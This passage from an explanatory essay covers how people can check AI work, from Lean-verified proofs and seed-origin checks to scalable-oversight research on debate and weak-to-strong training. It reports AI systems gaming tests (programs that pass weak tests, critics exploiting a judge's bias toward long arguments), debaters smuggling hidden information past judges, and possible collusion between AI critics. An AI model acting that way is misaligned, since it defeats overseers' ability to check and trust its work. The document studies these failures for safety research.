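Whether such a method exists is one form of P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose "yes" answers they can quickly check. Most computer scientists expect that they can't. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) puts his confidence in this at 96 per cent. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 after OpenAI and Anthropic disproved a stronger conjecture about how slow such problems must be, then raised it by a point after a related proof in November 2026.

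A claim that no solution exists is often harder to check. If the system tells the bookkeeper that no selection adds up to £200, she has no single selection to check and would have to rule out all 256. Sometimes there is a shortcut, such as when every invoice is for an even number of pounds and the payment is for £201, so she can see at once that no selection would work. Users can't count on having a shortcut, but as Cook points out, some problems do have certificates showing that no solution exists, and some optimisation methods produce a certificate that no better solution exists.

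### Seeds and ciphers

In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic used Claude to solve a puzzle whose answer was much easier to check than to find. The puzzle concerned the elliptic curves in a US standard for digital signatures, which help secure much of the web. Each curve depends on a long number called a seed. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen them to give itself a secret way to break the curves. The best available explanation was that an NSA employee had generated them from a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

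The seeds of the NIST elliptic curves came from an ordinary random number generator, started with the time on a computer's clock. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes how Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, checked this by writing his own version of the program. If it starts with the time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate it produces is the seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves. Other start times give the seeds of the other curves.

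A seed is 160 bits long, so a random candidate has about a 1 in 10^48 chance of matching a given seed. Anyone who runs the program and gets the published seeds doesn't need to trust Claude or Anthropic. People who can't program still have to trust somebody, but they can choose from many people who could run it and have no stake in the result.

The program produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody has explained why the NSA left out the others. The match doesn't by itself rule out a secret weakness, because the NSA could have tried different start times until one produced a curve it wanted. Valsorda calculates that even if the agency could have used any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates each time, it would have had only about a billion options. The technique that critics had proposed for planting a weakness relied on about 2^70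 options, or a thousand billion billion. A layperson can check the multiplication, but would need some knowledge of cryptography to know that this is the right comparison.

A solution to an old cipher can also be easier to check than to find. Carter Church, an AI engineer, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image of a coded letter that Napoleon's stepson had sent to a French marshal in 1809. Six hours later, Church had a readable account of troop positions. According to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), he had to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period. He told Live Science, in *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, that there was "essentially zero chance" of a wrong key producing coherent and historically consistent text.

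He is right about a letter of two dozen lines, but a very short message would be different, since three coded letters could stand for "the", "and" or "cat", depending on the key. Readable text is also weaker evidence that the details are right. The letter might have made just as much sense if the system had misread the symbol for one town. Church asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify the solution. Historical records can help too. Tech Times UK's *GPT-6 Astra Cracks a 108-Year-Old WW1 Cipher* (2026) reports that a developer known as Prinz used the same model to decode a German radio message, then matched its contents to naval records from 1918.

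### Proofs that a computer can check

Until recently, checking a new mathematical proof usually meant finding an expert with the time to read it. With a proof checker such as Lean, someone writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and the program tests whether each step follows from the axioms by the rules of logic. Formalising a proof in this way used to take a great deal of work. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says it took about 20 work-years to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. In 2026, Anthropic's AI formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

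On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the top row is *a*, *b* and the bottom row is *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The determinant stays fairly easy to compute as the table grows, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial.

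Both proofs came with Lean versions, which Aaronson says certify them well beyond what a journal would normally require. Lean checks a proof the same way whether a professor, a crank or a machine wrote it.

Software can check a formal proof even if no person understands it. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson writes that the proof had a Lean certificate (a version that software can check), but that apparently no human had yet understood it. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for many years, and she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. The certificate gave people strong evidence that the theorem was true before even a leading expert could follow the argument.

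### What does Lean leave to people?

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*

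In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Failing to exclude 0 is fairly harmless, because Lean won't accept a proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. If someone excluded 0 but wrote *n* = 3 instead of *n* ≥ 3, the statement would be true, and Lean would accept a proof of it. But the proof would cover only one case of the theorem, which mathematicians proved centuries before the full theorem.

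Readers can be similarly misled if they don't check what the formal statement covers. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that Lean had checked the main result.

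Checking the statement is usually much easier than checking the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but Anthropic's formal proof of it is 13 million lines long. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines. Reading it would take about 600 days at one line a second for eight hours a day. But some statements are long too. In one AI-written version, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof works, presumably because most mistakes in the definitions would have made the theorem false.

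Running the check can also require a powerful computer. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory while checking the Fermat proof, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean could also have bugs, and at least one has threatened its reliability. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, is more worried that Lean may be checking a different theorem from the intended one.

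A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean can change a step until Lean accepts it. Lean's check still establishes the theorem if the formal statement is right, but readers who want to learn from the written proof can't assume that Lean has checked its argument.

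Bastounis and colleagues also show that, in general, resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve, so no program can perfectly translate every possible text. A mathematician can still read one particular statement and see whether it is the one she meant.

Most users have to trust someone, and the proof checker Lean, which has checked hundreds of thousands of theorems, is a better authority than an author's reputation. Trusting it is like trusting a spell checker that other people have tested, except that Lean makes far fewer mistakes. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that believing a result because Lean accepts it is "basically an appeal to authority". He writes that he doesn't know OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them himself, but few people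 know much mathematics by that standard.

The bookkeeper has a specification problem too. The four invoices she checked add up to £200, but so do the invoices for £13, £22, £71 and £94, so she can't tell from a correct total which invoices the customer meant to pay.

### Is checking usually easier?

These problems are unusually precise, and AI safety researchers disagree about how far the lesson extends to other work. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) criticises the view, which he attributes to the researcher Paul Christiano, that checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth thinks that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as his keyboard or fridge, he would usually find flaws he hadn't noticed but would gladly have paid to fix. Because buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

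His best-known example is the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It uses some of the room's air to carry heat away and blows that air out of a window. Warm air from outside then leaks into the house through gaps to replace it. A buyer standing in front of the machine feels a cold breeze and is satisfied. Unless they know about the leak, they have no reason to compare the machine with a model that has a second hose to draw in outside air.

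Wentworth expects the same to happen when people delegate AI safety research to AI. He thinks they won't know what to look for, so the work will be bad in ways they don't notice. He thinks delegation could succeed, but doesn't expect it to in most cases.

One reply in the comments on his essay is that he is attacking the wrong claim. Christiano's side holds that evaluating something of a given complexity is easier than making it, which can be true even if evaluating it is very hard. A buyer who overlooks the problem with a single hose would be even less likely to design a better air conditioner. Another reply is that people gain enormously from relying on one another's work even when it is imperfect, just as a room with a bad air conditioner is still cooler than a room without one.

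This reply is right about the air conditioner, but checking isn't always easier than doing. Anyone with a computer can generate two 1,000-digit primes and multiply them. Nobody has a practical way to check that the product has exactly two prime factors unless they are also given the primes, which make the check quick. So the difficulty of checking work depends partly on what comes with it. Checking can also be harder because a programmer can stick to methods she understands, while a reviewer has to follow whatever methods the programmer chose.

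It can also be easier to confirm a flaw than to find one or to show that none exist. It is very hard to establish that a large program has no security holes, but if someone explains how to exploit one, a reviewer can try the attack. "No" and "yes" differ in the same way for the bookkeeper. This difference is one reason to use debate, in which one AI system criticises another's answer before a weaker judge. However, confirming some flaws doesn't show that there are no others.

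Wentworth's strongest examples are about specifications. He says he couldn't state precisely what would make a fridge the best one for him. If an AI system gave him a mathematical proof that a particular fridge was best, he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were right. For software, he expects that writing down what he wants in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code. In these cases, much of the difficulty of the work is deciding what it should be, and checking it requires the same decision.

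Wentworth therefore shows that users can't assume they will notice what is wrong with a piece of work, but his critics show that this doesn't make doing the work easier than checking it. The comparison isn't much help to a user who can do neither. They need to know whether there is a check that they, or someone they trust, can carry out.

It is hard to say how common hidden flaws are. Customers who haven't noticed a flaw will say they are satisfied, so customer satisfaction is weak evidence against Wentworth.

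### What does a check need?

Work differs in what a person needs in order to check it:

| What the check needs | Examples | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A rule | Spelling, factoring, formal proofs | A correctly spelt wrong word, or a valid proof of the wrong theorem |
| A test run | Code | Cases that nobody tested |
| A later outcome | Medical advice, business strategy | What would have happened otherwise |
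| An expert's reading | The argument of an essay, medical advice before the patient acts on it | Mistakes that experts share |
| Taste | The style of an essay | What readers with different taste would think |

The rows run roughly from the easiest checks to the hardest, with exceptions. Running a program can take seconds, but the user can still miss a serious defect, as many participants did in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. A reader choosing a story for their own pleasure needs only their taste to judge it.

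Medical advice and strategy both have to be checked against later outcomes, but this is much easier in medicine because many patients have the same disease. A trial can check a treatment for all of them, even though one patient can't check it from their own recovery. Suppose 60 per cent of patients recover without a treatment and 70 per cent recover with it. A patient who thinks it equally likely that the treatment has this effect or none, and who then takes it and recovers, should raise their confidence in it from 50 to only about 54 per cent. In a trial with 1,000 patients in each group, a difference of ten percentage points would be nearly five times its standard error.

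Wentworth imagines a product that works only if all 100 workers do their part correctly. If it fails, a worker may not be able to tell whether their own part was at fault. A company's strategy also has many parts, and its outcome depends on competitors and the economy as well. The company usually carries it out only once.

Some parts of an essay are easier to check than others. Someone who doesn't know the subject can look up the spelling, dates and quotations, but may not be able to tell whether the argument is sound or whether the author has ignored the best objection. Correct dates are only weak evidence of a good argument, especially when the essay comes from an AI system that rarely gets dates wrong.

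Users can sometimes ask for work in a form that is easier to check. Someone who can't judge whether a contract is safe can ask the system to quote any clause that would let the other side raise the price, and then read that clause.

When checking is quick, even an unreliable system can be useful. If a system finds the right factors of a number only once in 20 attempts and each check takes a second, the user can expect a correct answer after about 20 seconds of checking. This user is a perfect judge in the earlier model of choosing among drafts, even if they know almost no mathematics.

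AI companies also benefit when work is easy to check, because they can reward a system for correct answers rather than for answers that people like. In *Math 2.0*, the mathematician Tao (2026) gives objective checking as one reason AI has advanced so far in mathematics. He observes that users can increasingly get solutions to open problems without special expertise, and contrasts this with AI's performance on tasks that are subjective or depend on the real world. The argument that AI work can't exceed its user's judgement is therefore weakest for the tasks AI does best. For tasks at the bottom of the table, both the user and the company training the system may struggle to recognise better work.

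### Would you take a treatment that nobody understands?

In the October 2026 lecture that those slides come from, Tao asked how comfortable people would be taking a cancer treatment designed by AI. The treatment would have a formal certificate of correctness and would have passed a phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before approval, but no human would understand how the AI found it. The computer scientist Hullman (2026) reports in *Verification Is Not Knowledge* that critics thought a patient with stage 4 cancer would obviously welcome such a treatment.

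They are right about that patient. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and trials can show that a drug helps people without explaining why. A trial is better evidence here than a formal proof, which can show that the treatment works in a mathematical model of the body but not whether real bodies behave like the model.

Hullman thinks the critics miss Tao's worry that the AI might have passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in it. Suppose the trial measures whether tumours have shrunk after a year. An AI searching millions of compounds for one that will pass might find one that shrinks tumours for a year but damages the heart in the third year, even if nobody intended this. Similarly, Wen and colleagues' models learned to write incorrect programs that passed simple tests.

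A healthy person offered the same treatment to prevent cancer therefore has much more reason to refuse it than the dying patient does. The healthy person has many years to lose, and the trial is less informative about those years.

Understanding would help people decide what else to test. The mathematician Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people without understanding can't work out what they need to know, which is also the problem with the air conditioner. Hullman adds that somebody has to be able to answer for a scientific claim when it fails. If patients' hearts begin to fail in the third year, doctors who know how a drug works have some idea where to look and which patients to warn first. With this drug, they would have to work it out from scratch or ask the system that designed it.

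## Can other AI systems help a weaker judge assess stronger work?

A user who can't check a piece of AI work can ask a second AI system to check it. The user can't judge the second system either, but it may find a mistake that the user can confirm once they know where to look, as Mollick did with the error in his first paper.

AI companies need this kind of help too when they train their systems on people's ratings. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) gives the example of a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment. If the people grading the report don't understand the science, they can't reward the system for getting it right. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to help graders do this.

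### Testing a method when nobody can judge the work

Researchers can't test an oversight method on work that nobody can judge. In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that an AI model can do better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get good work out of the model without help from experts or anything experts have written, and experts then assess the result. For example, people with no medical training might try to make a model give only sound medical advice, which doctors would then assess. A method that kept passing such tests might also work on tasks where even the experts know less than the model.

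Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they needed no experts. Participants could interact with the model only by chatting with it. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants could consult for only five minutes. People using the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

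The study was very small, with five participants for each set of questions. Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five from the results because that person did too well without help to count as a non-expert.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts to see how people had got these results. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the right answer and 5.6 when they didn't, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer, and otherwise accepted the model's.

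A person can outscore the model by answering the questions they know and accepting the model's answers on the rest. Suppose they know the answers to 40 per cent of the questions, and the model gets 70 per cent right whether or not the person knows the answer. Alone, the person guesses among four options on the rest and scores 40 + 15 = 55 per cent. With the model, they score 40 + 42 = 82 per cent, without catching any of the model's errors on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Once the model can correctly answer every question the person can, this strategy only matches the model's score.

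The message counts are only weak evidence that people did this, because harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The strategy also can't explain the gains on the stories, because participants could not have known them beforehand. Transcripts of the conversations about the stories showed no link between length and accuracy.

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which they gave 106 people 48 questions each about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also got a list from GPT-4 of things to look into.

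GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for people with the list and 74 per cent for people without it. Each participant did about 16 hours of research in total, but on average they would have done at least as well by accepting all of GPT-4's answers.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when they were wrong. One participant found nothing that disputed a wrong answer and decided it must be right. But finding nothing is weak evidence when you don't know where to look, and the list often didn't help. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39 per cent of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer.

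Shi and colleagues' comparison of catch rates suggested that AI help can even make people worse at finding errors. In both studies, the AI mostly helped by explaining or supporting its own answers. In debate, a second system attacks those answers.

### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). One AI system answers a question, and another argues that the answer is wrong. They respond to each other for a fixed number of turns, and then a judge decides who won. If a company uses debate for training, the winner gets the reward.

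Suppose a company's ledger has a million entries, and an AI system reports that they add up to £48,213,906. A second system disputes this total. The judge can add up ten numbers, but not a million. So the first system splits the ledger into ten blocks of 100,000 entries and gives a total for each, and the judge checks that these ten totals add up to £48,213,906. If they do, but the overall figure is wrong, at least one of the ten must be wrong. The second system disputes the seventh. The first system splits that block into ten smaller ones, and the process repeats until the dispute is about ten entries, which the judge adds up.

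The judge has added up only 60 numbers and doesn't have to trust either system. If the original figure was wrong, the second system can always point to a block with a wrong total, so it will win. If the figure was right and the first system gives true totals, any block the second system challenges will be correct, so the first system will win.

Irving and colleagues proved a much more general result. A single system can convince a judge with limited time of a "yes" answer to any question in NP, such as the bookkeeper's question about her invoices. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can correctly answer any question in PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can work out with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists expect PSPACE to be much larger than NP.

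A board game shows why a second system helps so much. To prove that White can force a win, a single system might have to describe White's response to every possible sequence of moves by Black, which could take longer than the judge's lifetime. But if one perfect player takes White and another takes Black, they can play one game, and the judge only has to see who won.

### What if neither system can find the flaw?

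The second system won the argument about the ledger because it could find the wrong block. In many arguments, the flaw is harder to find. Suppose the first system gives a 1,000-step argument that a new reactor design is safe. The second system has good reason to think the design is dangerous, but it can't tell the judge which step is wrong, so it loses even though it is right. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The first system may not be able to find the flaw either.

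In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a different kind of debate to deal with this. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover then challenges one estimate as too high or too low, and they repeat the process for that smaller claim.

If the estimator judges that exactly one of the 1,000 steps is false but can't identify which one, it can give each step a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. To win, the prover has to show that one of these estimates is wrong, which is hard if it can't locate the flaw either. So the estimator no longer loses just because it can't find the flaw.

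This protection limits the method to questions whose true answer has an argument that survives small errors in the estimates. An argument with 1,000 essential steps doesn't survive them, because if each step has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is only about 37 per cent. An honest prover would therefore need a sturdier argument, such as one that rests on several independent pieces of evidence. It isn't clear how many important questions have such an argument.

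### When does an AI critic help?

Experiments on debate have given mixed results. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had AI systems debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't see. Debate helped the judges, and it helped more when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. The same year, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Judges who could see everything the debaters could didn't consistently do better with debate than on their own.

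So part of the benefit in the first study probably came from debaters quoting passages the judge hadn't read. That is still useful to someone who has to sign a 300-page contract and won't read all of it, but less so to someone who has read all the code and can't tell whether it works.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this harder case in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They paired stronger AI models with weaker AI judges on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. The stronger model answered each problem. The same model, acting as a critic, then said whether it agreed and why. The judge saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decided whether the answer was right. The researchers compared this setup with consultancy, in which the stronger model argued for its answer unopposed.

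They scored the judges on how well they identified both right and wrong answers, so that a judge couldn't do well just by approving everything. Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings:

| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Problems the stronger model solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
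| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the judge's instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. A critic could give the judge something specific to check, such as an input that would make a program fail.

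Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the pairings where debate helped and those where it didn't. The first was whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two failed pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, so it could add little to the judge's own assessment. The stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that alone wasn't enough for debate to help.

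The second was whether the judge checked what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues read the judges' reasoning in cases where the verdict was correct. In consultancy, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of these cases, depending on the format. With a critic, this fell to between 16 and 31 per cent, because the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Judges in the successful pairings almost always kept checking.

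It is hard to know how much each condition matters, because there were only five pairings, and both conditions held in the same three and failed in the other two. The successful pairings also had the most capable models, so some other effect of capability might explain the results.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals left 94 to 99 per cent of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairings. So a user can try a simple version of debate by giving an answer to a second AI system and asking for a single criticism, preferably with a test that would show whether the criticism is right. Earlier research also found that AI critics help people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invent problems, which is another reason to ask for a test.

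In the successful pairings, the judges' scores were within three points of the critic's own, so a judge who simply believed the critic would have done about as well. But these critics weren't trained to win arguments, and a dishonest critic could mislead a judge who believes everything it says.

Elasky and colleagues suggest checking whether the critic outperforms the judge before relying on debate. This is good advice for code, but the check requires problems with known answers, which the café owner doesn't have for marketing ideas.

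### Can people judge a debate?

The judges in those experiments were AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

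Carro and colleagues wanted to know whether a debate could correct mistaken beliefs. One of their questions was about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement was that the policy limited an existing market, and the false one was that it supported exploratory research. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably choose the false one.

In the main comparison, debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In consultancy, a single copy of Claude argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. This made no clear difference to accuracy, which was 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after.

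The improvement is statistically significant, but random guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. The debate group began below that, presumably because many of them had false beliefs about the subject. The experiments averaged about 100 people each, and with a group of that size, 57.6 per cent isn't clearly better than chance or than the consultancy group's final score. So the debates seem to have corrected some false beliefs, but they didn't make people reliable judges.

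Combining people's verdicts may help. Accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent in groups that used weighted voting. People who were very confident after a debate were right more often, unlike the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study.

When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance.

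The verdict in a debate can depend on how the debaters argue as well as on what is true. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that manipulative rhetoric moved people's verdicts on detective stories by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it.

Another problem is that these tests compare debate to a consultant who is wrong half the time, while real AI systems are right much more often than that on many questions. A user can therefore do quite well by accepting every answer, and debate is useful only if it does better than that. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was right 75 per cent of the time. People who could chat with it were right 69 per cent of the time, and those who also saw its arguments for both answers were right 73 per cent of the time. Recchia and colleagues knew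 of no published test in which an oversight method had helped human judges do better than they did with a leading AI model that could choose which answer to argue for.

### What happens when systems train by debating?

Debate may be more useful for training models than for judging a single answer. Wen and colleagues' models learned during training to persuade judges who couldn't check their work, and a critic might prevent this by pointing out the models' tricks to the judges.

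Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge voted eight times on whether each answer was right, and in ordinary training the model's reward depended on how many votes its answer got. In debate training, a critic argued against each answer before the judge voted, and got the rest of the reward. If six of the eight votes went to the answer, the model got 0.75 and the critic got 0.25. The critic was the same model in a different role, so it improved as training went on.

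In ordinary training, the judge kept raising its rewards after the answers had started to get worse. With debate, both the judge's verdicts and the model's answers stayed accurate for much longer. At its best, the model got 74.7 per cent of new problems right with debate and 72.6 per cent without it. When the researchers trained it on the true answers instead, it reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between ordinary training and training on the true answers.

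The difference of two percentage points is small, but it grows if training continues. A company that doesn't know the true answers can't tell when to stop.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long arguments. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms became much longer and it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of up to 150 words. They admit that these limits can stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly, and they think critics will usually learn to exploit the judge unless something prevents it.

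They also tried an even weaker judge, which the model learned to fool faster, but letting the model reply to the critic made up for this. Rebuttals may therefore help in training, even though they made little difference to the verdicts in Elasky and colleagues' experiment.

Much more would have to be true for training like this to show that a system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out an argument for safety based on such training and the research problems that must be solved to make it convincing, including obfuscated arguments. The experiments so far provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments because they mostly used short debates or problems with answers that are easy to mark.

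### What if the system is far more capable than the judge?

Oversight gets harder as the gap between the system and its judge grows. Engels and colleagues measured this in 2025 with four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a game about hiding backdoors in code, and one about wargames. They rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. A gap of 400 points means the stronger player should win about ten games out of 11. At that gap, the weaker side succeeded most often in debate. In all four games, it succeeded less often as the system it oversaw became stronger.

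One response is to oversee in stages, so that people supervise a slightly stronger system, which supervises a slightly stronger one, and so on. Adding stages makes each one more reliable because the gaps are smaller, but it also creates more chances to fail. If each of ten stages works 95 per cent of the time and they fail independently, the chain works about 60 per cent of the time.

A judge can also reach the right verdict but be misled about something else. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system whether to replace its scanner. The right answer is yes, and the system could support it with the scanner's age, running costs or record of faults. It mentions only the faults, which are real. The hospital makes the right decision but comes away distrusting the manufacturer, whose other machines are good. A critic looking only for a wrong answer has nothing to object to.

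*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a mathematical version of this problem. In its model, a debater reports a long series of probabilities, and the judge accepts reports that are slightly off. The debater can nudge each one slightly up or down to pass the judge information unrelated to the question. No single nudge affects the verdict, but the hidden information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues suggest having the opponent check whether the reports lean the same way over several rounds. This limits the problem without removing it, and they haven't tested how much it would affect real judges.

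Researchers disagree about whether any of this will be enough for systems far more intelligent than people. In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, debated the question with Geoffrey Irving, now chief scientist at the research organisation Resolution. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that Yudkowsky expects "superalignment", or making such systems do what we want, to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving strongly disagreed.

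In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky objected to methods like debate, arguing that sufficiently intelligent AI systems could learn to cooperate even if people set them against each other. A critic cooperating with the first system would not point out flaws in that system's work, so nothing important would seem wrong to the judge.

The theory behind debate assumes that each system tries to win. Kenton and colleagues found some support for this in current models. When they gave their model instructions meant to make it misbehave, the rewards for winning overcame the instructions and its answers still improved. But this is only weak evidence about a much more intelligent model, whose reasoning might lead it not to follow its rewards.

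In a June 2026 interview with Reed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Irving said he expects a "phase shift" when models go beyond human intelligence, and that nobody has a strong argument that the AI companies' safety plans will still work after it. He and Yudkowsky agree that the plans are unproven but disagree about whether research can fix them in time. Experiments on models that people can still mostly check won't resolve that disagreement.

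Paul Christiano, another of debate's inventors, expects better ways of grading AI work to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

AI companies may not be using these methods much yet. Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production. Companies don't publish everything they do, so one may be using debate without having said so.

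## Can a weaker supervisor train a stronger system?

Debate is meant to improve a weak judge's verdicts. Researchers have also tried training a stronger system on those verdicts without correcting the mistakes. Surprisingly, the system often ends up better than the judge.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, showed this at OpenAI, using a small AI model in place of the human judge. For each task, they did three things:

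1. They trained the small model (the weak teacher) on correct answers. It learned the task imperfectly, then labelled new examples, so some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained a larger model (the student) on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

They tested all three models on questions with known answers and worked out how much of the gap the student had closed. This is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

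PGR = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (fully supervised student − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60 per cent of the questions right, the student 72 per cent, and the copy trained on correct answers 80 per cent. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as the copy trained on correct answers.

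Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took millions of times more computing power to train than the smallest. Students beat their teachers in almost every combination, but by very different amounts:

| Task | PGR |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Choosing the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, but sometimes above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size |
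| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

The last row is the least encouraging, because companies rely on this kind of prediction when they train systems on human approval.

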